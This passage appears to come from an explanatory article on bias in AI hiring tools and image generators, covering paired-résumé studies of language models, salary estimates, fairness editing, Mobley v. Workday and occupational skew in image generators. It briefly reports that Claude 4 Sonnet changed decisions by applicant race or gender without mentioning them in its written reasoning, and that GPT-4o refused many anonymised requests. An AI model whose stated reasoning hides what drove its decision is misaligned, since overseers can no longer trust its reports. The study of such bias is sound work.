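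The same experiments suggest when deleting proxies helps. They measured proxies by training a second model to predict the sensitive attribute from the other data, with a score of 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For gender in the census data, the score was 0.93. Wrong labels generally did the most damage in datasets with scores above 0.9, and removing the strongest proxies from those datasets reduced the damage. In a dataset with a score of 0.68, removing proxies made little difference. Deletion is therefore worth trying when the second model predicts the attribute well, though it rarely removes the whole problem.

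More elaborate methods can also fail when many labels are wrong. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) compares its own method with ordinary training and four earlier methods on face photographs. When the researchers raised the label bias from 0.2 to 0.4, the accuracy of ordinary training fell from 84.8% to 77.0%. The four earlier methods then scored between 72.1% and 78.0%, and none was clearly fairer than ordinary training on any of the three fairness measures.

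Labels can also be wrong for more than one reason. Adriaensen and colleagues tried to correct labels for whether people in celebrity photographs had their mouths slightly open. The mistakes were related to whether the person was smiling or had high cheekbones and whether the picture was blurry. Correcting for several of these factors together worked better than correcting for one, but gave only part of the improvement that came from training on cleaned labels.

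A company may not notice that a correction has failed, because its test data usually has the same biased labels as its training data. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) shows this with models that mark out regions of an image. The researchers corrupted more and more of one group's labels in a set of celebrity photographs. As corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the performance gap measured with the corrupted labels fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, which made the model seem fairer. But the gap measured with the correct labels rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. The researchers warn that a correction designed to close the measured gap could increase the real one. Ceccon and colleagues recommend that developers with only a little carefully checked data on a disadvantaged group keep it for testing instead of adding it to the training data.

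## How current language models judge job applicants

The corrections in the previous section are for a company that trains a model on its own past decisions. An employer can now instead give a résumé to a general-purpose language model and ask whether to interview the applicant. The model's associations between gender and work come from its training text, which did not include the employer's files, and its developer then adjusted its behavior through post-training. The Amazon tool's preference for men therefore doesn't reliably predict whether such a model will favor men or women, so researchers have had to test these models directly.

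### Paired résumés

Most of these tests use a method that economists developed to test human recruiters. The researcher writes two applications identical except for the name, sends both, and repeats this thousands of times. The two applicants are equally able by design, unlike those in real hiring records, so any consistent difference in the answers must come from the name.

In the best-known résumé experiment, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, using names common among either white or Black Americans. Employers called back about 6.5% of the applicants with Black names and about 3.2 percentage points more of those with white names, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). In 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger version, with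 about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). Gao and colleagues give the gap as 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation.

Those differences are callback gaps. For gender, the callback gap is the percentage of men who advance to an interview minus the percentage of women who do, when their résumés are identical. A positive number means that men have the advantage. Pairs in which both applicants get the same answer cancel out, so the gap also equals

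(pairs where only the man advances − pairs where only the woman advances) / all pairs.

The method measures how a recruiter or a model responds when only the name on a résumé changes, so it can miss historical bias that has already affected the résumé. If women have weaker résumés because earlier employers passed them over, a model that ignores names completely will show no callback gap in the test but will still select fewer women.

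### Thirteen models and 48,048 pairs

Gao and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind on language models, covering 14 models for race and 13 of those for gender. They used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four applicants for each, with schools, grades and past jobs. They gave each applicant a Black man's, a Black woman's, a white man's and a white woman's name in turn. This produced two man-woman pairs per applicant, or 48,048 pairs for every model.

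The prompt told the model that it was a hiring manager screening an application. It gave the company, job title, location and date of the advertisement, followed by the applicant's details, and asked for a one-word answer, "yes" or "no".

| Model | Share advanced | Only the man advanced | Only the woman advanced | Callback gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 1,750 | 827 | +1.92 |
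| GPT-5.4-mini | 81% | 1,738 | 1,684 | +0.11 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 45% | 1,873 | 1,886 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 499 | 586 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 819 | 1,016 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 834 | 1,087 | −0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 1,200 | 1,502 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 1,208 | 1,531 | −0.67 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 45% | 1,681 | 2,008 | −0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 3,097 | 3,503 | −0.84 |
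| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 597 | 1,484 | −1.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46% | 1,991 | 3,008 | −2.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,137 | 3,926 | −5.80 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that clearly favored men. Ten of the 12 later models favored women, and GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash had no detectable gap.

The researchers used McNemar's test to distinguish a preference from chance. The test uses only the pairs in which the man and the woman got different answers. Its statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), where b is the number of pairs in which only the man advances and c is the number in which only the woman does. A model with no preference would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty. GPT-3.5-turbo's value is 330 and GPT-5.4-mini's is 0.8. After a correction for testing 13 models at once, Gemma's small gap is no longer significant, which leaves nine models favoring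 women.

The size of a gap is hard to judge without knowing what share of applicants the model advanced. Claude 3 Haiku advanced only a quarter of them, so its gap of 5.80 points means it advanced roughly 28% of the women and 22% of the men. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced nearly everyone, rejecting about 10% of the women and 8% of the men. Its gap was only 1.92 points, but women were about a quarter more likely to be rejected. An employer with 100 applicants for one job would have to reject far more of them, and nobody knows how large GPT-3.5-turbo's gap would be then.

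The results for race followed the same pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favored white names by 2.12 points, while the 13 later models either favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, or showed no clear gap.

### Did post-training reverse the gap?

Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced old patterns in its training text, that later post-training pushed models past equality, and that better methods have since brought some of them back toward it. OpenAI's models fit this account well, moving from +1.92 to −1.85 to +0.11. The race and gender gaps also tend to correlate across models, as they would if a single kind of training had shifted both.

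Gadhia and colleagues' study of stories about workers gives the idea some support, since post-training made female characters more common. But Gao and colleagues tested only models that had already been through post-training, including GPT-3.5-turbo, so they compared older and newer kinds of post-training.

A bigger problem is that GPT-3.5-turbo is the only 2023 model in the test, and models of its generation have favored women in other tests. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports experiments from a 2024 thesis on seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2. The researchers showed each model 120 real résumés under different names and asked whether it would hire the person. Across the models, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde,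 Hirota and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark, JobFair, in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. GPT-3.5 was one of two models with a significant bias in all three industries tested.

GPT-3.5-turbo favored men when it had to give a one-word answer about entry-level jobs, but other questions seem to have produced the opposite result. The models of 2023 may therefore not have favored men in general, and the reversal between model generations could partly be due to the task.

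Gao and colleagues also took a risk by using only one prompt. In work by Bufan Gao and Elisa Kreiss, which Hoffstedde and colleagues cite, small changes to a prompt often shifted or reversed a model's gender bias. The prompt also left out the job description, so the models had to judge suitability from little more than a title. The researchers switched off GPT-5.4-mini's option to reason before answering, which an employer might well leave on. They also do not explain why GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of applicants in the race test but 45% in the gender test, even though both tests used the same prompt and the same kind of applicant.

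The evidence that most models from 2024 to 2026 slightly favor women in this task is stronger than the evidence for why they do. Other researchers have found the same result with different résumés, prompts and languages.

### Men get higher salary estimates

Keita and colleagues also tested salary estimates, which favored men. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) estimated a salary for every version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with training in fairness.

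The male versions got a higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap ranged from $756 to $2,715 a year, or 0.98% to 2.82% of the women's average, and stayed positive in all 48 ways the researchers analyzed the data. The fairness training in the senior expert's description made little difference. When the models considered the whole profile, it changed the gap significantly only for GPT-3.5, where the gap narrowed by $321.

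However, the versions differed in more than the name. In one example, the woman is Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her), an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while the man is Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him), a "technical" professional and a "technical lead". Keita and colleagues chose such words because people tend to describe women as warm and men as forceful. But an employer might pay a technical lead more than a people manager regardless of gender, so part of the gap could be due to the job described.

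To find out how much, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and gave some men the women's descriptions and some women the men's. The table shows the results for the ordinary recruiter, as a percentage of the average estimate for the original female versions.

| Model | Effect of a man's name, title and pronouns | Effect of the male-coded descriptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (not significant) | +1.03 | +0.62 |
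| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |

The descriptions raised the estimate in every model. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models, but only in Llama when the models played the senior expert. GPT-3.5 was no longer available for this part. The descriptions work as proxies for gender, much as "executed" may have done in Amazon's models. If women's résumés and references contain more words like "understanding", removing the name would not remove the part of the pay gap that comes from those words.

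### How both results can be true

An employer that used the same model to choose interviewees and set salary offers could invite slightly more women to interviews and then offer them slightly less money. The model answers each question separately, so favoring women in one answer doesn't mean it will favor them in the other.

Keita and colleagues and Gao and colleagues tested different sets of models and used different signals of gender, so comparing their results is weak evidence that any single model favors women for interviews but men on pay. GPT-4o-mini, which both studies tested, favored women by 1.85 points for interviews when the pairs differed only in name, but a man's name had no detectable effect on its salary estimates. Its pay gap seems to come from the descriptions. The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek, which favored women for interviews by 2.12 points and, in the recruiter's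 role, estimated a salary 1.47% higher when given a man's name, title and pronouns. However, the two teams may have used different versions of DeepSeek.

Gerszberg and colleagues found both preferences in the same experiments, using the same résumés and names. The models they tested generally rated women as more qualified and were more willing to hire them, yet all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average. Mistral had the widest gap, offering women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men, but only for consulting jobs and under one of the prompts. Averaged over all industries, no model's gap reached 3 cents. The models are old, so the study shows that a model can favor women in hiring and men in pay, but it doesn't establish how common this is now.

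Models may treat salary and interview questions differently because the questions resemble different tasks. Estimating a salary is close to predicting what such a person earns, and models' training text contains a great deal about what men and women earn. Full-time working women in the United States made 84 cents for every dollar men made in March 2024, according to figures that Gerszberg and colleagues cite. A model that has learned this will guess higher for a man, which is a plain case of historical bias. The gap in models' estimates is much smaller than the real one, but the real one compares people in different jobs. Deciding whether to interview someone looks more like a question of fair treatment, and developers may have trained their models harder on such questions. Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that models overcompensate when a question seems to risk a biased answer. This is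 plausible, but none of these studies tested it. A test would require asking the same model both questions before and after post-training.

### Telling a model to be fair

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried adding four different instructions against bias to the prompt, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. In simple tests, the gaps almost disappeared.

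The researchers then made the task more like real hiring by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, or by telling the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. The same instructions then failed, and interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always favoring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps were generally smaller for gender than for race. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

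Phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, like those on Meta's careers page, don't seem to explain the gap, which stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted them all. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap in one setting, but it came back when the researchers added the top-10% rule. It is therefore hard to guess what Gao and colleagues would have found with reasoning switched on.

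Reading a model's reasoning doesn't help employers detect bias much either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's race or gender changed, but it never mentioned race or gender in its written reasoning.

As an alternative, Karvonen and Marks edited the models from the inside, by changing the lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text at each step of processing. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about men and for texts about women, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to get a direction u with length 1. This resembles the gender direction in word embeddings. They measured how far along u the average man and the average woman lie, and called the midpoint b. While the model reads a résumé, every activation v is replaced with

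v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. Suppose the average man is at 5 and the average woman at 1. The midpoint is 3, so an activation at 4.6 moves to 3, and so does one at 0.8. Nothing changes at right angles to u. The researchers did the same for race.

Editing the four open models this way brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1. The researchers had found the directions using invented texts, often with names, but the edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network, such as Howard's or Georgetown's. On a standard test of general knowledge, the edit lowered Mistral Small 24B's score by 0.1 points and Gemma-3 12B's by 3.7.

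The earlier correction of word embeddings left much of the gender pattern in place, and this edit may leave traces too. But Karvonen and Marks were only trying to stop gender from affecting the decision, not to erase everything a model associates with it, and the edit achieved that. It requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic could make the edit, but an employer who rents the model can't.

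Any employer can hide applicants' names. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested this in Japan, where women hold only about 11% of management positions. They had 60 American résumés rewritten in the standard Japanese format, made versions of each with 12 male and 12 female names, and asked five models in Japanese to score the candidates from 1 to 10. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. They also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, which is hard to explain as the models copying Japanese companies' past preferences. GPT-4o showed the strongest preference, and Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant one.

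An instruction to disregard names and gender reduced the lean to 0.14 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. Removing the names eliminated the lean almost entirely, which was inevitable because the names were the only difference between these men's and women's résumés. A real résumé may reveal gender without a name, for example by mentioning a women's college or a women's chess club. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests when a privacy marker replaced the name.

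In the Japanese study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the résumés and was also one of the five judges, a weakness that Hoffstedde and colleagues acknowledge. This could affect how high its scores were, but not the difference between the scores for men and women, since both had the same résumé.

### Mobley v. Workday

These experiments use prompts that researchers wrote, and much less is public about the tools that employers buy. Derek Mobley filed the main American lawsuit over such tools, *Mobley v. Workday*, in February 2023. Workday sells hiring software, and Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. HR Dive reports that some rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that no person had made them.

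Part of Mobley's complaint against Workday describes historical bias without using the term. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Mobley alleges that Workday's tools rely on biased training data and that one of them learns only from a company's current employees. He also alleges that this tool will recommend fewer candidates from a protected group if the employer disfavors them. Workday told the court that the tool only connects employers to other companies' AI products.

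The age claim rests on disparate impact, a legal theory that does not require intent to discriminate. The plaintiffs must show that a specific practice causes a significant disadvantage for a protected group. This approach suits historical bias better than a paired-résumé test does, because it compares outcomes for real applicants, whose résumés may differ because of earlier unfairness.

Workday argued that it wasn't the employer. The court accepted that Workday was not an employment agency, but held that it could count as an "agent" of employers who had delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim together. This was a preliminary step for which the legal standard was low, and more than 15,000 people have since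 joined. On June 22, 2026, she let claims under California law go ahead but dismissed one of the race claims and a claim about Workday's own hiring.

Workday denies the allegations. It told HR Dive that its tools don't make hiring decisions and look "only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". Even so, the tools could still discriminate, because job qualifications can be proxies for those traits. Workday also said that it tests its products for harm to protected groups. But according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, a magistrate judge ruled on May 29, 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the test results, so the plaintiffs will not see them.

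On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age group and to refuse a wider class action over race, sex, age and disability, which it said could cover millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored or screened most of the 15,000 people, since each employer chooses which features to switch on. It also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections and did not analyze age, because the data Workday handed over did not include it.

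Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. That is a reasonable argument against inferring bias from a string of rejections, but it is weak evidence of whether the features changed anyone's chances, because most applications end in rejection or silence. Judge Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

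### Rules for hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of each sex and race, so it can reveal unequal outcomes but not their cause. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit criticizing the city's enforcement.

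A Connecticut law known as SB 5, in force since October 1, 2026, prevents employers from defending against a discrimination claim by saying that AI made the decision. Mills calls it the strictest rule on employers' liability in any American state.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating historical bias itself. It classes recruitment systems as high-risk and requires their developers to examine training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence the data it will learn from later. It also requires the data to be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A complete and accurate record of a company's unfair decisions might meet that second requirement, but developers who examine it honestly should find the bias. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the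 European Commission proposed postponing them for recruitment systems, until December 2027 at the latest.

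## How image generators exaggerate who does which job

A request for "a photo of a scientist" doesn't specify a gender, so an image generator usually has to supply one. Many generators draw almost only men in jobs where nearly half of the workers are women, a greater imbalance than historical bias alone would produce. Some causes of this amplification lie in the training pictures, and others in how a model turns a request into an image.

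### From captioned pictures to a new image

A text-to-image model learns from pictures paired with captions. Stable Diffusion, a family of models that anyone can download, learned from collections called LAION, which take pictures and their accompanying text from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the people in a LAION collection of 400 million pairs. Of the roughly 200 million people who appeared large enough to label, the software labeled 42% as men and 35% as women, and could not assign the rest to either group.

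During training, the computer adds random noise to a picture, from a light speckle to complete static. A neural network receives the noisy picture and its caption and estimates the added noise. Training adjusts the network to make these estimates more accurate. When a picture is nearly all noise, the caption is the best clue to what is underneath, so the network learns what pictures captioned "scientist" tend to look like.

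To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and the user's request. The network estimates the noise and the program removes a little of it, repeating perhaps 30 times until the picture is clear. The starting noise is usually different for each picture, so the same request can produce a man one time and a woman the next.

A separate program called a text encoder turns the request into a list of numbers for the network, much the same job as the word embeddings described earlier. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared neutral requests with masculine and feminine versions in three Stable Diffusion models, which used two different encoders. In all three, the gender bias was already present in the encoder's numbers and carried through to the finished picture.

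### How 60% can become 95%

Suppose 60% of the training pictures captioned "scientist" show men. A model that sampled faithfully from what it had learned would draw a man about 60% of the time, while a model trained on the same pictures that always produced the most likely case would draw a man every time.

Some kinds of training reward always choosing the most likely case. If 60% of scientists are men, a program guessing the gender of a scientist it can't see will be right 60% of the time if it always guesses "man", but only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) if it guesses "man" at random in 60% of cases. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, trace the study of amplification to a 2017 paper by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, which showed that programs that predict several labels at once, including gender, can exaggerate the biases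 in their training data.

An image generator, by contrast, is trained to learn the whole range of pictures, not just the most likely one. But most generators use a setting called guidance, which makes the picture fit the request more closely. At each step, the network makes one estimate using the request and another using an empty request, and the program exaggerates the difference between the two. The guidance scale, w, sets the amount of exaggeration, and a scale of 1 leaves the difference unchanged.

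If gender were the only way in which pictures differed, guidance would have this effect:

odds of a man with guidance = odds of a man for an empty request × r^w

Here r is the odds of a man for "scientist" divided by the odds for an empty request. Suppose an empty request gives equal numbers of men and women, so the odds are 1, and "scientist" gives 60 men for every 40 women, so the odds are 1.5. Then r is 1.5. At a scale of 1, 60% of the scientists are men. The share rises to 77% at a scale of 3 and 95% at 7.5, the default for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

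Real pictures differ in many other ways, so the real effect is less regular. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured it for 25 occupations, using four wordings for each, in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*. For occupations that are mostly male in the American workforce, raising FLUX.2's guidance scale from 1 to 5 increased men's share of the pictures in 96.2% of cases, by an average of 18.2 percentage points. For mostly female occupations, it increased women's share in only 39.6% of cases, by an average of 13.1 points. Stable Diffusion 3 showed the same pattern, with a smaller difference.

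Kim and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the pictures from an empty request, which lean toward women. Guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes a request from an empty one, so it pushes even a balanced job toward men. For example, if an empty request gives 60% women and a job's pictures are evenly split, the formula gives 69% men at a scale of 3. A job with 60% women would not change. In FLUX.2, guidance left the balance unchanged at about 63% women. When the researchers adjusted the empty request to lean less toward women, the asymmetry shrank.

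The number of steps also affects bias. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) changed only the settings of finished models. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, men's share of the lawyers ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, generally rising with the number of steps, so women's share ranged from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77. In tests on image collections with a known bias, low guidance and few steps could make the output less biased than the training data, while high guidance made it more biased. Roos and colleagues suggest that high guidance pulls each picture toward the average of its category, making unusual cases less likely.

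Settings explain only part of the skew. Kim and colleagues developed a correction for guidance and measured how far FLUX.2's pictures were from an even split at the worst guidance scale for each occupation. The correction reduced the average distance from 44.3 points to 36.0, so most of the imbalance remained.

### Early audits and an objection

Early audits compared generated pictures with employment statistics. For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations. All of the flight attendants looked like women, and 99% of the software developers looked white, while 56% of American software developers are white. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) found that OpenAI's DALL-E 2 generated no Black people for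 72% of the occupations tested. According to Gupta and Brown's *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a 2023 audit by Sasha Luccioni and colleagues covered 150 occupations and found that men and white people dominated the pictures.

Roos and colleagues point out that these comparisons can't show whether a model exaggerated its training data or copied data that was already more skewed than the workforce. Seshadri and colleagues tested this by comparing Stable Diffusion's pictures with LAION's for 62 occupations. They used Zhao and colleagues' measure of amplification,

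A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures. For engineers, T was 25 and G was 10, so the amplification was 40 − 25, or 15 points.

The average over all the occupations was 12.57 points. But the researchers noticed that the training captions differed from their own short requests. Captions often mention gender, especially when it is unexpected, as in "male nurse". They mentioned it for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Suppose 1,000 pictures of mechanics include 200 women. At those rates, 64 women and 560 men have captions that don't mention gender. Women are then 20% of all the mechanics, but only about 10% of those whose captions leave gender out, as a typical request does.

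Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions that were more like the requests.

| Basis of the comparison | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the job | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the request | 6.76 |
| Captions worded most like the request, without gender words | 4.35 |
| The training captions themselves used as requests | 0.68 |

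The last figure is low partly because many of the captions specified which gender to draw. Amplification was 2.05 points for captions that didn't.

This objection changes the explanation, because much of what looked like exaggeration by the model was accurate copying of pictures whose captions leave gender out. Users still see the same results, since most people type something closer to "a photo of an engineer" than to a detailed web caption. The results also depend heavily on wording. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

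Girrbach and colleagues also found a close link between the training data and the output in their study of LAION. For more than 2,000 kinds of people, they compared women's share of the training pictures with their share of Stable Diffusion's pictures. A straight line through the data explained about 64% of the variation. As with the word embeddings, though, a strong correlation doesn't rule out exaggeration.

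### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown compared four generations of Stable Diffusion (1.5, 2.1, SDXL and 3 Medium) on ten occupations historically dominated by men and ten by women. Each model generated 20 pictures for each of five wordings per occupation, such as "a headshot of a nurse", for a total of 8,000 pictures. Software called DeepFace then labeled each person as a man or a woman.

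Men made up 76.4% of the people in the pictures. In American labor statistics, women's share of these 20 occupations averages about 50%, so pictures that matched the workforce would have shown roughly equal numbers of men and women. Gupta and Brown's figures imply that the results differed greatly between the two groups of occupations.

| Occupations | Women in the workforce (average) | Women in the pictures |
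|---|---|---|
| Historically male | 20% | 5% |
| Historically female | 81% | 42% |
| All | 50% | 24% |

In the historically male jobs, the models exaggerated an existing imbalance. The clearest case is scientists, who are 48% women in the labor statistics but were 1% to 18% women in the pictures, depending on the version. Programmers are 22% women, and the models drew at most 3%. There were exceptions, such as pilots, who are 9% women but were 12% to 20% women in the pictures from the three earlier versions.

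The pattern is different for historically female jobs. Social workers are 82% women, but Gupta and Brown report a low of 22% in the pictures from version 2.1 (their own table of gaps implies 20%). They call this amplification too, because their measure subtracts women's share of the workforce from women's share of the pictures. By Seshadri and colleagues' measure, a fall from 82% to 20% would count as a slight reduction in bias, since 20% is a little closer to an even split. The model has reversed the stereotype that social workers are women, so "men as the default" describes the result better than "exaggeration".

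Men's share rose from 77.0% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 77.3% in 2.1 and 81.0% in SDXL, then fell to 70.1% in 3 Medium. In that last version, teachers and social workers were 55% women, but pilots became 98% men.

Some of these numbers may be unreliable. DeepFace learned mainly from real photographs, and one of the two researchers checked its labels on only 50 pictures. The researcher and DeepFace agreed on 48, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate above 10%. Some job categories also combine occupations with very different shares of women. "Scientist" covers physicists, who are about 20% women, and psychologists, who are about 75%. The 46% given for cleaners is an average of janitors, at 29%, and housekeepers, at 89%.

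Other studies cast more serious doubt on Gupta and Brown's figures. Gupta and Brown report that 40% of SDXL's nurses were men. Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, labeled 500 of SDXL's nurses by eye and found no men. All 50 of SDXL's nurses were also women in Hammad and Sowah (2025), *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested five models, including Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and found that women were 96% of the people in nursing jobs on average. Even if the other four models drew only women, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium must have drawn at least about 80% women for the average to be that high, but Gupta and Brown report 58%.

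The wording of the requests may explain part of the difference. Gupta and Brown also ran SDXL at 512 × 512 pixels, whereas Vandewiele and colleagues used 1024 × 1024. DeepFace may also have labeled many women as men, which would inflate the overall figure of 76.4%. This would affect the historically female jobs most, because they have the most women to mislabel. The evidence that models draw mostly men in those jobs is therefore weak. The evidence for scientists is stronger, since Hammad and Sowah found that only 4% of SDXL's scientists were women.

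### Other open models

Girrbach and colleagues tested five image generators on all 575 occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. For most occupations, the generated images showed almost only men. Women made up about 1% of the people in images of construction jobs, but they dominated a few groups, including nursing, veterinary and social jobs. Larger models were not noticeably less biased than smaller ones.

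Some models lean the other way. Vandewiele and colleagues tested six open models on five hospital jobs. They made 100 pictures for each combination of job and portrait style, such as "corporate" or "beautiful", and labeled all 15,000 by hand. All six models depicted every nurse as a woman. The table shows women's share of the pictures for the other jobs, averaged over the styles.

| Model | Surgeon | Cardiologist | Hospital director | Paramedic |
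|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 0% | 7% | 15% | 0% |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 0% | 4% | 57% | 7% |
| Qwen-Image | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 77% | 27% | 83% | 91% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8% | 8% | 15% | 33% |
| SDXL | 3% | 7% | 18% | 37% |

Women make up 22% of American surgeons, according to the figures Gupta and Brown use. Five of the six models drew far fewer women than that, and FLUX.1-dev drew far more.

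Portrait style also made a large difference for some models. With FLUX.1-dev, 95% of the surgeons in "beautiful" portraits were women, compared with 33% in "corporate" ones. Qwen-Image drew only male surgeons in every style. Girrbach and colleagues included Flux models in their study and still found that men dominated most occupations, so FLUX.1-dev's tendency to draw women may be partly due to the portraits and the hospital setting.

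*BiasIG* (2026) found that seven newer models, including SDXL, were relatively balanced by sex but did poorly on race. A model can be balanced by sex overall even if it draws only women as nurses and only men as surgeons, so this finding does not necessarily contradict the other studies.

Commercial models are harder to compare because their developers can change a request before the model receives it. Hammad and Sowah found that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 drew more women than men in 28 of 30 professions, and 82% of the surgeons it drew were women. The system rewrote every request, often adding a gender and an ethnicity, so these results don't show what the model would have drawn from the original request.

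Equal numbers wouldn't remove every difference either. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) specified the worker's gender, and the models drew the gender requested. In their examples, the man does the job while the woman poses for the camera. Counting men and women would not detect this representational harm.

### Why this goes beyond historical bias

A model that learned from an accurate record of today's scientists, 48% of whom are women, and sampled from it faithfully would draw about the same share of women. Historical bias in the workforce therefore can't explain a result between 1% and 18%. Pictures from earlier decades could account for some of the gap, and they would be a form of historical bias because they accurately record a time when fewer women were scientists. Other causes come from how people choose and caption pictures, or from the model itself.

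The figures for engineers help to separate these causes. Women are 16% of American engineers. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, they were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures, so the pictures were more balanced than the workforce. But among pictures whose captions didn't mention gender, women's share was only 10%, the same as in Stable Diffusion's output. For this job, the extra skew seems to come mainly from what people leave out of captions. (The comparison with the workforce is rough, because LAION's pictures come from many countries and years.)

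These causes need different fixes. A developer could rewrite captions so that they mention men's gender as often as women's, or lower the guidance scale, though pictures would then match the request less closely. Neither change would remove the inequality in the workforce. A generator that matched the labor statistics exactly would still draw 84% of engineers as men, and whether it should is a separate question.

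### Generated pictures as training data

Generated pictures can also become training data for later models. For example, someone asks for a scientist, gets a man and posts the picture on a website with the caption "scientist at work". Common Crawl copies the page, a developer builds a new collection from the archive, and the next model learns from the picture as if it were a photograph. The output can enter the data without first changing who works as a scientist, unlike in the cycle that Suresh and Guttag described.

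The effect depends on what share of the collection is generated. Suppose 60% of the real pictures of scientists show men, but a generator draws men 90% of the time. If a tenth of the pictures in the next collection are generated, men's share rises to 63%. If half are generated, it rises to 75%. A model trained on that collection that also exaggerates men's share would draw even fewer women than the last one.

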